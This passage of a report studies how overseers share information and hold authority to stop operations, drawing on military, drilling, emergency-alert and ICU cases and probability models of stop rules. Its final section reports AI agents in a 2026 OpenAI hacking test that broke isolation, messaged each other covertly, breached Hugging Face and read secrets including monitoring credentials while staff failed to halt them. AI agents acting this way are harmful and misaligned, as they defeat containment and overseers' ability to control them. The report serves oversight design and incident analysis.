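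Mica Endsley, who wrote the standard definition of situation awareness, replied that shared awareness had only ever meant that team members need the same understanding where their jobs overlap, not that everybody should know everything. This narrows the dispute considerably, since both sides would give a surgeon and an anaesthetist different screens and would want them to agree on whether the patient is bleeding.

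Tailored displays are better if designers can tell in advance who will need what, because nobody has to search through other people's data. But Alberts and Vassiliou point out that an organisation may not recognise an important fact when it receives it, let alone know who needs it. An open display at least gives the right person a chance to come across it. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for unfamiliar dangers, but those are also the dangers people are most likely to interpret differently.

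### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s checking the no-fly zone over northern Iraq for hostile aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS radar plane was on duty to control the aircraft in the area and identify unknown ones. GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

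| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The F-15 pilots | Two unidentified helicopters were ahead | Held their fire and asked for guidance |
| The AWACS controllers | Black Hawks had flown into the zone | Warned the pilots |
| The command officer on the AWACS | The F-15s were intercepting helicopters | Ordered them to stop |
| The Black Hawk crews | Their own position and route | Very little, because they were on another radio frequency |

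The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had unknown aircraft on their radar. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the AWACS had electronic information about friendly aircraft near that spot, and friendly signals appeared on several crew members' screens, but none of the controllers told the pilots. The day's schedule didn't help the pilots either, because it listed the helicopters' flying times only "as required".

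Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm this. The wingman hadn't been able to identify them but didn't say so, and each pilot fired one missile.

The last safeguard was the command officer, who travelled on the AWACS to watch and listen for the director of operations. Pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft to this officer so that headquarters had time to check before anyone fired. These pilots didn't make that report, but members of the Air Force's inquiry board thought this made little difference, because the officer already knew about the intercept and the pilots had reason to believe he was listening.

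He had noticed the intercept and had the authority to stop the pilots. He testified that he was working out whether the helicopters might be bait in an Iraqi trap. He didn't think the pilots had committed themselves to an attack, and he had no idea they would act so quickly. Despite his careful attention, he didn't intervene in time because he misjudged how long he had.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational scholar Scott Snook used the bystander experiments to explain part of why so many people on the AWACS did nothing. One controller was handling the helicopters and another the fighters, so each had some reason to think the other was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Snook also described "practical drift", in which each group slowly adapts the written rules to its own daily work until the groups' practices no longer fit together. GAO's findings are consistent with this.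 Officials told its investigators that discipline among the F-15 pilots had slipped, and the board's legal adviser said that calling the command officer might no longer have been common practice.

Snook's account is plausible, but an inquiry can't establish that responsibility diffused. The controllers may not have connected the friendly signals with the pilots' reports, in which case they failed at an earlier step. To tell which happened, we would need to know what a single controller with both sets of information would have done. Stanton and Salmon's idea of compatible knowledge fits best here, because the pilots didn't need the controllers' whole display and one radio call with one fact would have been enough.

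The military's first corrections were of that kind. Within a day, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule and spelled out the AWACS crew's duties more fully. Assigning blame was harder. The military investigated 14 officers but court-martialed only one, the senior director on the AWACS, who was acquitted.

### The Uruzgan air strike, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a summary of the inquiry led by Major General Timothy McHale. The commander of a nearby Special Forces unit had believed that insurgents were moving to reinforce others in the area.

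A Predator drone, flown by a crew at a base in the United States, had followed the vehicles for more than three hours. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains that analysts at other bases watched the same kind of video and helped drone crews interpret it, while an air controller with or near the troops passed messages between the crew and the ground commander. In this case the analysts were in Florida. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction from the inquiry's files, describes alarm there before dawn and a commander who began to reinforce the team on duty.

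The video was ambiguous, and people had reasons to read it as hostile. CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that some of the men seemed to be providing security for the convoy, and that its movements matched radio messages in which militants called for reinforcements. It also reports that someone spotted two children near the vehicles and that the drone crew passed this on inaccurately. McHale's inquiry found that the crew ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force.

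The ground commander could have called off the attack, and had waited several hours for the situation to become clearer. But he depended on others to tell him what the video meant, and he didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The analysts could object only by sending a message through other people. Staff at the higher command posts could have given him evidence that the convoy wasn't a threat, and the inquiry blamed them for not doing so.

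A simple calculation shows why more analysts might not have helped. Suppose that each of n analysts has a probability p of noticing a reason for doubt, and that a doubt gets through the drone crew and the air controller to the ground commander with probability r. Then

P(the commander hears of the doubt) = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × r

If p is 50% and the crew and the controller each pass on a doubt 80% of the time, r is 64%. One analyst then gives the commander a 32% chance of hearing the doubt. Ten analysts raise this to about 64%, the most that any number of analysts could achieve. The formula assumes that someone who plays down one analyst's doubt will also play down the next one's, which seems realistic for a crew that has made up its mind. A direct line from the analysts to the commander would help more than a hundred extra analysts.

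The helicopter crews stopped the attack when, after the first shots, they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. They were looking at the people from a different position, and they could stop shooting without persuading anyone else. Their view exposed the mistake, much as the radar sites did in the false missile alarm of 1979, but only after they had already hit people.

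People interpreted even the explosions differently. Several military observers watching the live video thought at first that the vehicles had struck a Taliban bomb, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Afterwards the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, but the special operations headquarters initially refused to report that civilians had probably died, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

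This is hard to call a bystander effect, because the drone crew misreported what it had seen and the command posts analysed the information badly. Many people watched, but most of them relied on relayed messages, and the people relaying them already had a theory about what was happening.

### When senior commanders take over

A live view can also lead senior people to intervene too much. A general who can watch a patrol on a screen may start giving it orders, even though the patrol's leader can hear the street, talk to the residents and see what the camera doesn't show. Junior officers may then learn to wait for instructions. The political scientist P. W. Singer called such commanders "tactical generals" and described one who watched drone video for hours and then personally chose the size of the bomb to drop.

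Stories like this show that it happens, but not how often, or whether the general's choices were worse than those the people on the spot would have made. A fair test would compare similar operations with and without a senior officer watching, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. In the incidents covered by the two official inquiries described above, moreover, the senior people did too little. The command officer on the AWACS didn't call off the fighters, and the command posts in Afghanistan didn't correct the ground commander.

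About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, the command officer on the AWACS intervened when he overheard F-15 pilots preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft. The pilots thought it was inside the no-fly zone. He judged that it was outside the zone and might be bait, and told them to stop. They ignored several calls before he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. The pilots' representative complained, and the director of operations replied that the command officer's word was final. This kind of intervention would have saved the Black Hawks, though it may well have felt like interference to the pilots.

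Senior commanders can do harm when they override a plan without knowing how it fits together. During Hurricane Katrina, the general in charge of the military task force told the National Guard to cancel a federal plan to evacuate the Superdome, a stadium full of people who had fled the flood. He didn't tell the federal emergency agency that had made the plan, and Alberts and Vassiliou report that the evacuation started at least a day late. But this was a failure to share information, and there is no sign that he intervened because he had a live view of the operation.

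Taking over a decision is different from calling a halt. Suppose that a local commander judges correctly 90% of the time and a remote one 80% of the time, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that danger and safety are equally likely. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the local commander will be right in 69% of those. If the remote commander always overrules the local one when they disagree, the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 80%.

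Now suppose that the remote commander can only stop an action that the local one wants to take. Most of these stops will still be mistakes, but they are worthwhile if wrongly going ahead does more than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly stopping (0.69 ÷ 0.31, before rounding). Holding fire for a few minutes over northern Iraq would have done almost no harm, since the officials GAO interviewed saw no threat that required the pilots to hurry. A distant overseer who knows less than the people on the spot can therefore be a good choice to interrupt an operation even if they would direct it poorly.

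## Who may stop the system, and how many must agree

The command officer over Iraq could call off the F-15s because everyone, including the pilots who complained, accepted his right to do so. Few overseers of an AI system have similar stop authority, which is the recognised right to pause or stop a system without asking anyone else. An overseer with stop authority may still have no duty to use it, meaning that nobody has given them the job of stopping the system and nobody will ask them to explain if they don't. They may also lack the means to stop it, such as a password or switch. Giving overseers the same view of the system doesn't give them the authority, duty or means to stop it.

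### The Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were getting ready to leave an oil well they had drilled for BP. Oil and gas leaked into the well, shot up to the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Drillers call a leak into the well a kick. If they notice it early enough, they can close the well with the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed.

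The rig was sending live data to several companies on shore. The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the national commission on the spill describes who could see which data and who was supposed to monitor it.

| Who | Live data | Job of watching for a kick | Could close the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driller and assistant driller (Transocean, the rig's owner) | All of it | Yes | Yes |
| Mudlogger (Sperry Drilling, a contractor) | All of it | Yes | No, only warn the driller |
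| Well site leader (BP's senior person on the rig) | All of it | As a supervisor | Through the crew |
| BP's engineers in Houston | One of two data systems, no video | No | No |
| Anadarko and MOEX, BP's partners in the well | The same | No | No |
| Sperry's staff on shore | The same | No, customer support only | No |
| Transocean's staff on shore | None | No | No |

BP had set aside a room on shore, with data screens, for each of its working rigs. Staff mostly used these rooms for meetings, and the data were "not ever monitored". BP and its partners looked at the feed to study the geology. Four organisations on shore therefore had a shared view of the well, but none was using it to look for a kick.

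At 8:52 p.m., the well site leader, Don Vidrine, called a BP engineer in Houston, Mark Hafle, about a later stage of the work. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen and asked whether everything was OK. The data probably showed no sign of a kick until about 9 p.m., after that exchange, so Hafle probably could not have prevented the disaster by spotting one during the call.

Soon afterwards, at 9:01, the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise. It should have kept falling, because the crew were pumping seawater into the well to replace heavier drilling mud. They stopped the pumps at 9:08, when the pressure should have held steady, but it rose by another 250 pounds per square inch in six minutes. These readings were on the feed to shore. The crew noticed something odd only at about 9:27. Mud burst onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43, and the first explosion followed at 9:49.

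Someone on shore who had recognised the problem by 9:10 would have had at least 20 minutes to telephone the driller before gas got past the blowout preventer. It is much less certain that anyone would have recognised it. The crew were also emptying tanks and using cranes, which disturbed other readings, and people on shore couldn't see them doing it. The mudlogger had 12 screens and was one flight of stairs from the driller. He took a ten-minute break at about 9 p.m., looked back over the data when he returned, and saw nothing wrong. A colleague in Houston with the same training and fewer screens might well have missed the problem too.

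On the other hand, a person whose only job was to watch the pressure wouldn't have had the distractions of the rig. BP had reviewed earlier drilling problems and found that warning signs were usually present but lost in a mass of data. It planned to begin tests in late 2010 of a system for monitoring wells from shore.

The people who did have the right, the duty and the means also failed to act. The driller and his supervisor stopped the pumps at 9:30 and spent about ten minutes trying to explain the strange pressures instead of closing the well. They didn't tell the mudlogger, BP's well site leader or their own senior managers on the rig. Earlier that day, the crew had misread a pressure test as proof that the well was sealed, so they may no longer have thought a kick was possible. The *Chief Counsel's Report* concludes that closing the well first and investigating afterwards would have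 prevented the blowout.

People can also lose the means to stop a system while they argue about whether to use it. After the explosions, a supervisor named Chris Pleasant went to the bridge to disconnect the rig from the well. The captain told him to calm down and said they weren't disconnecting. Two other senior men backed Pleasant, and he pressed the button at about 9:56. The control panel responded but the equipment on the seabed didn't, probably because the explosion had already damaged the cables. The captain's objection made no difference only because it was already too late to disconnect.

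In 2016, the National Academies' *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* considered how much people on shore should do. Representatives of the American oil industry agreed unanimously that authority over operations should stay on the rig, with good reason, since the people there know which pumps and cranes are running. The committee saw remote monitoring as support and expert advice, and didn't endorse requiring it at all times. But it insisted on explicit rules for how staff on shore should raise the alarm. Companies that monitored from shore had such rules, but they differed from one company to another.

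"Authority over operations" includes both running the rig and interrupting it. The industry's argument is strong for running the rig but weaker for halting it briefly, as with the remote commander.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the warning during a drill. The agency's director knew by 8:08 that it was false, and the governor knew by 8:09. Yet the agency didn't send a correction to phones, televisions and radios until 8:45.

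Everyone at the agency already knew there was a problem, and nobody wanted the public to keep believing in the missile. Almost all of the delay therefore came at the later steps of responsibility, authority and means.

The best-known explanation is that the state agency mistakenly believed it had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before retracting the alert, as Oliveira (2018) found in the state's official inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*. FEMA said that Hawaii had held the authority to cancel or retract its own warnings since 2012, PBS reported in *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert*. The state agency's administrator, Vern Miyagi, admitted as much to reporters, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

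Oliveira's timeline suggests that this mistake accounts for only a small part of the delay:

- From 8:07 to 8:26, staff telephoned counties, police and broadcasters, and posted on social media.
- From 8:26 to 8:31, they tried to reach FEMA, discussed which type of message to use, and got FEMA's agreement.
- From 8:31 to 8:45, they wrote and sent the correction.

Asking FEMA took five minutes at most. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), an account by an investigator at the Federal Communications Commission, reports that the conversation itself settled the matter in 45 seconds. Believing they needed permission may also have discouraged staff from starting sooner, though a timeline can't show this. But permission played no part in the last 14 minutes, when someone had to create a correction because the agency had none ready. The agency's own planners had already pointed out that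 the checklist needed an "all clear" message, and Oliveira found that writing that part would have prevented the delay. A second state review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), also attributed the delay mainly to the lack of any system for dealing with a false alert.

Hara also found a widespread belief that the governor and other elected officials were mainly responsible for telling the public, although state law gives that duty to the agency's warning centre. Several of those officials tried to help, including the governor, who passed on the agency's message on Twitter at 8:24 and said he couldn't do so earlier because he didn't know his password. One employee had told friends on a personal Facebook page at 8:13, several minutes before the agency posted anything on its official accounts.

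At 8:12, a colleague told the officer who had sent the warning to cancel it. The officer didn't respond, so another colleague took the mouse and cancelled it. This stopped the warning from reaching more phones, but people who had already received it got no notice of the cancellation. An AI company could make the same mistake with a button that prevents an agent from starting new tasks but leaves its current ones running.

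One person sent Hawaii's false missile alert alone, by choosing the wrong item from a menu and clicking "yes". McGinnis (2018) testified to the US Senate, in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented it, because only the sender believed the missile was real. The recording that began the drill contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". The others had heard the first part, so they were a good check because they hadn't made the same mistake. They were also in the same room, so asking one of them would have taken seconds. The agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test.

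The agency had its safeguards the wrong way round that morning, because one person could alarm the whole state but two organisations had to discuss whether to reassure it. Some caution about corrections is sensible, since telling people to relax during a real attack could be disastrous. But a second officer could have confirmed that this was a drill as easily as FEMA could, and much sooner.

### Remote intensive care

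Remote intensive care offers a way to test whether distant watchers do more good when they have authority. Specialists in a control room follow the vital signs and records of patients in many hospitals and can talk to bedside staff by video. Some hospitals let the remote doctors order treatment, while others mostly want their advice.

Eric Thomas and colleagues (2009) studied six American intensive care units before and after they introduced remote monitoring. Local doctors gave the remote team full authority over treatment for only 31% of patients. For the rest, it could intervene only in a life-threatening emergency. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers found no significant change in deaths.

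Craig Lilly and colleagues (2011) studied seven units at one American medical centre, where the remote team had a more active role. The team checked whether staff were following good practice, and could step in if a patient was unstable and the bedside team was slow to respond. The researchers estimated that the adjusted odds of dying in hospital fell by 60%.

The unadjusted death rates hardly support the idea that authority explains the studies' different results. They fell from 12.0% to 9.9% in Thomas's study and from 13.6% to 11.8% in Lilly's, so the fall was slightly larger where the remote doctors had less authority. Lilly's unadjusted rates amount to a drop of only about 15% in the odds of dying. The rest of the 60% drop comes from adjusting for differences between the patients before and after. That adjustment may be right, but the contrast between the two studies depends on it.

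Lilly's hospital also changed much more than who could give orders. The remote team audited routine care, such as measures to prevent blood clots and infections, and fewer patients developed complications. Some or all of the benefit may have come from these audits, which wouldn't have required much authority over treatment. Both studies also compared patients from different periods, and other things could have improved over that time.

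TELESCOPE, a Brazilian trial published in 2024, avoided that last problem by randomising 30 intensive care units. In half of them, a remote specialist led daily rounds by video and staff received regular feedback on the unit's performance. Patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 8.1 days with the service and 7.1 days without it. About 42% died in hospital with the service and 40% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. This is the best-designed of the three studies, but it tested scheduled advice rather than continuous watching by someone with the power to act.

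The studies show that adding distant experts doesn't reliably save lives. They can't show whether giving those experts authority to order treatment would change that, because no two studies differ only in authority. Comparing patients within Thomas's study wouldn't help much, since local doctors chose which ones to hand over. A hospital could answer the question by keeping the remote team and its screens the same and randomising whether the team may order treatment or only recommend it. Companies that use AI could run the same comparison with an outside monitoring team.

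### Rights that people don't use

Many employers give every worker the right to stop a job that looks unsafe. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (David Weber and colleagues, 2018) examines what helps and hinders people in using that right. Its title describes much of the problem, because a worker who stops a job still has to finish it, usually by the same deadline and while colleagues wait.

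Even raising a concern can seem like too much trouble. Early on the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the mudlogger on the previous shift told an assistant driller that pumping mud to a supply boat would make it harder to spot a kick. The assistant driller said he would deal with it but never got back to her. The mudlogger on duty that evening was similarly worried about all the work going on at once but told nobody. Both had been hired to watch the well and could see that the conditions for watching it were poor, but neither seems to have pressed for the work to stop.

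The same well had taken a kick in March, and the crew needed about half an hour to recognise it. BP then told its drilling staff to be ready for some false alarms and not be afraid of them. A month later, the crew still spent ten minutes looking for an explanation instead of closing the well.

It's hard to persuade people that false alarms are welcome, because a sensible rule for stopping produces so many of them. Suppose that pausing an operation costs a company $50,000 and an accident would cost it $50 million. The company should want a pause whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.1%. A worker who stopped the operation a thousand times at that level of risk would be right about once. Few supervisors would be pleased with that worker, and most workers know it. They will wait until the danger is clear enough to justify the stop to other people, and by then the risk may be 20% or 50%.

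A formal right to stop a system is therefore a poor guide to how readily people will use it, and so are records of past use on their own. If nobody has stopped an AI agent for a year, perhaps nothing alarming happened, or perhaps everyone was too worried about looking foolish. An organisation could find out by staging alarming behaviour and seeing who stops the agent, and it could make the right more credible by thanking people who stop the agent needlessly.

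### One call, two calls or all five

When several overseers have the right to stop a system, someone has to decide how many of them must agree. Suppose there are five, and each independently calls for a stop in 60% of real dangers and 2% of harmless cases. If the system stops when at least k of n overseers call for it, and each calls with probability q, then

P(stop) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n−j), summed from j = k to n

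where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. With q at 60% this gives the share of real dangers that the group stops, and with q at 2% the share of harmless cases. The last two columns of the table show what happens if 30% of each overseer's mistakes, both misses and false alarms, are ones that all five make together.

| Calls needed | Dangers stopped | Harmless cases stopped | Dangers stopped, some mistakes shared | Harmless cases stopped, some mistakes shared |
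|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.6% | 88% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.4% | 85% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.01% | 71% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 34% | Almost none | 43% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 8% | Almost none | 13% | 0.6% |

If overseers are independent, requiring two of them to call for a stop instead of one reduces the share of real dangers caught by 8 percentage points and eliminates 96% of false stops. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts a month, 5 of them serious, letting any one overseer stop the system would cause about 96 false stops a month, or three a day. Requiring two would cause about 4 a month, but the group would miss a serious case roughly every two months instead of every 20.

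The better rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false stop. With these figures, one call should be enough if a missed danger is more than about 240 times as bad. If it is between about 3 and 240 times as bad, two calls are better. A ten-minute pause in an experiment does so little harm that almost any serious danger would be more than 240 times as bad, but the same might not be true of shutting down an AI system that a hospital depends on. The same five overseers could therefore reasonably have one rule for pausing a system and another for switching it off.

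Requiring all five overseers to agree before stopping the system is a bad rule for nearly any purpose. Under this rule, they stop only 8% of real dangers, although each overseer alone would stop 60%. An organisation that wants "consensus" among its overseers before it acts has adopted something close to this rule, perhaps without noticing.

Shared mistakes make a second call less valuable as confirmation. In the example with 1,000 alerts, 54% of stops under the two-call rule are justified if the overseers are independent, but only 35% are if 30% of their mistakes are shared. With the same 30% shared, all five would call for a stop in about 0.65 serious cases and 6 harmless ones a month, so nine in ten unanimous stops would be false. Complete agreement would then be more likely to come from a misleading signal that fooled everyone than from a real danger that everyone saw. If the five always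 made the same mistakes, every rule would catch 60% of serious cases and stop 2% of harmless ones, so there would be no point in having more than one overseer.

The calculation also assumes that people call for a stop equally often under every rule, which is probably false. If one call is enough, each overseer has a reason to leave it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose this reduces each person's chance of calling from 60% to 40%. The group would still stop 92% of real dangers under a one-call rule. With equally reluctant overseers, a two-call rule would stop only 66%, so requiring just one call is a considerable advantage where people are likely to hesitate.

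Reaching a second person takes time, too. This hardly matters when the second officer is at the next desk, as in Hawaii, but an evaluator could need an hour to find someone in another company at three in the morning. If the harm will come within minutes, a rule that requires two people may mean that nobody stops the system in time.

### Acting alone

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared such rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), using organisations that choose which projects to accept. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator accepts it, while in a hierarchy every evaluator must approve it in turn. If each of two evaluators accepts a project with probability f, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − f)² and a hierarchy with probability f². The polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

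If any one of five overseers can stop an AI agent, the decision to stop is a polyarchy, but the decision to continue is a hierarchy, because the agent runs only as long as all five allow it. People may prefer "anyone can stop it" to "everyone must approve it", although both describe this rule. Sah and Stiglitz's comparison also shows why neither form is always better. If most of what an agent does is harmless and false stops are disruptive, requiring unanimous approval to continue wastes a lot of good work.

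In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related danger that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone. The action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, and the person who values it most is likely to have overestimated its value. The larger the group, the more that person tends to overestimate it.

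Suppose that stopping an AI system would in fact do slightly more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each overseer's estimate of that value is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and an overseer stops the system if the estimate comes out above zero. One overseer would wrongly stop it 16% of the time. With five independent overseers, at least one would do so 58% of the time:

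1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 ≈ 0.58

Each of the five would have to require an estimate above about 0.8, instead of above zero, to get the whole group back to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should move towards what the group would decide, for example by talking it over first or letting a majority decide.

Conforming to the others' judgment is good advice when they have considered the question. It is dangerous when the only sign of their opinion is silence, because that would be another case of pluralistic ignorance. If there is time, asking them is much better than guessing. If there isn't, the unilateralist's curse is a poor reason to withhold a short pause that anyone can undo, because a mistaken one does so little damage.

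The curse also gets weaker when overseers make the same mistakes. If all five made the same error, they would wrongly stop the system 16% of the time, the same rate as a single overseer. Groups with varied information and methods are therefore most at risk of having one overconfident member stop the system, but they are also the most likely to spot a real danger.

### Counting who could have prevented the harm

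Under some voting rules, no single participant can prevent a harm, even though everyone has a say. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, propose a way to check for this. They treat a process as a series of choices, each controlled by at most one agent, which could be a person, a company or an AI. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point in the process leading to it, that agent could have ruled it out whatever the others did. A process has k-oversight if, for every harm that could result from it, at least k agents are responsible.

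Three overseers vote in turn on whether to halt a dangerous AI agent, and halting it takes two votes. The first two vote to let it continue, so the third can't halt it. The second couldn't have guaranteed a halt either, because it would still have needed the third's vote, and the first would have needed a vote from one of the others. All three took part, but none could have prevented the harm alone, so the process doesn't have even 1-oversight. If each of them could halt the agent alone, the process would have 3-oversight.

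In Mohsen and Naumov's example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes. Each factory can use two of the lakes, four factories can use each lake, and the fish in a lake die if all four use it. Suppose one AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can save the fish by sending one load to each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. If fish die, either agent could have prevented it alone, so the process has 2-oversight. If one agent decided for all six factories, the process would have only 1-oversight.

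They prove that if any way of dividing up the decisions achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough to achieve it. They also give a method that finds such a division quickly, even for a large process. For example, suppose an AI agent wants to delete a company's old backups. Someone has to give it access, someone has to approve the deletion, and someone can restore the files for a day afterwards.

1. Label each stage with the number of bad decisions that still stand between it and a loss that nobody can prevent. The day after the deletion gets a 1, the approval a 2 and the request for access a 3.
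2. Give all the decisions with the same label to one agent, and use a different agent for each label.
3. The label at the start is the highest k that the process allows, which here is 3.

This works because a single decision can lower the label by at most one, and whoever makes the decision always has an option that doesn't lower it. The backups can be lost for good only if the label falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so each of the three agents will have had a chance to prevent the loss. If the company gave all three decisions to the same person, it would have only 1-oversight. If it let the AI agent delete the files instantly and permanently after one approval, no arrangement of overseers could achieve more than 1-oversight from then on.

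Information security has a similar principle called separation of duty, under which different people carry out the crucial steps of a process. Mohsen and Naumov add that (k + 1)-oversight protects against k conspiring agents, since at least one honest agent could still have prevented the harm. But two AI monitors built on the same model count as two agents in this calculation, even if they share many blind spots.

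K-oversight also considers only what agents could have done. An agent counts as responsible even if it was asleep, misread the warning or thought the matter was someone else's job. The driller and assistant driller on the Deepwater Horizon could each have closed the well, but neither did so in time. The measure also ignores false stops unless the designers list them among the harms. A company that lets any of ten overseers halt an AI agent would score very well for preventing damage by that agent, even if one nervous overseer halted it needlessly every day.

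The measure is still a useful test of proposals for a shared view because it depends on who controls each decision, not on how many people are watching. If a hundred more people could watch the backup process live, it would remain at 3-oversight. To reach 4-oversight, the company would have to add another point at which someone could prevent the loss, such as a second day during which a different person could restore the files.

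## What overseers saw and did in the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents they were running had acted against outsiders. The accounts give dates and sometimes exact times, so readers can trace who had the first warning sign, whom they told, who could have stopped the agents, and how long it all took. Most of the accounts come from the organisations that made the mistakes, and they describe the agents in much more detail than they describe the staff.

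### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI, its staff had several signs that something was wrong.

| Date | Sign | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No known intervention |
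| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff | Traced it to the test and the agents' message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A crashed server that someone had taken over | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the server offline, rebuilt it, and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Anyone who read it | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
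| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Security staff | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

OpenAI had plenty of time to prevent the break-in, which came about six and a half weeks after the first sighting, two weeks after the June alert and six days after the July response. Time was short only after the agents got in, when they went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

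On 27 June, the on-call staff knew which test the alert came from, and that the agents were exchanging messages and using the same server to move around the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they still thought the test could continue. They may have been reassured that an alert about hacking came from a hacking test. But the test didn't require the agents to contact each other, so it didn't explain their messages, which were the strangest part of the activity.

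The responders intervened on 5 July by taking the server offline and revoking the agents' passwords. However, the leaders in charge of the response didn't notice the message board or understand its significance, and they treated the incident as a security hole to close. Rebuilding the server happened to wipe the agents' messages, but the agents found another way to leave them the day after testing resumed.

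Those leaders might have decided differently about resuming if they had been told what their colleagues saw in May and June. But the on-call staff in June knew about the message board and still advised carrying on, so telling the leaders might have made no difference.

After Hugging Face's announcement, each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those passwords after its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Once the companies shared their findings, they connected the evidence in less than a day. They had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking as a worried customer.

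An earlier comparison wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut the agents off. It might have protected OpenAI, where agents took control of a group of research servers on 19 July. The alert that day came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

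Stopping everything took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still running.

### What the investigations leave out

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board over five days, or roughly nine a minute, day and night. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. No human overseer could have read all the messages, though almost any page of them would have shown that supposedly isolated agents were in contact. To analyse the records, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

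OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing, but they stand by their findings.

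OpenAI's account covers a longer period but focuses on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Neither investigation explains what the team in May did with its discovery, whom the on-call staff consulted in June, or whether anyone disagreed with their advice. Those facts would show how responsibility worked inside the company.

OpenAI's judgement of its staff also differs between two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". More may come out in legal proceedings. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

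### Anthropic and Irregular

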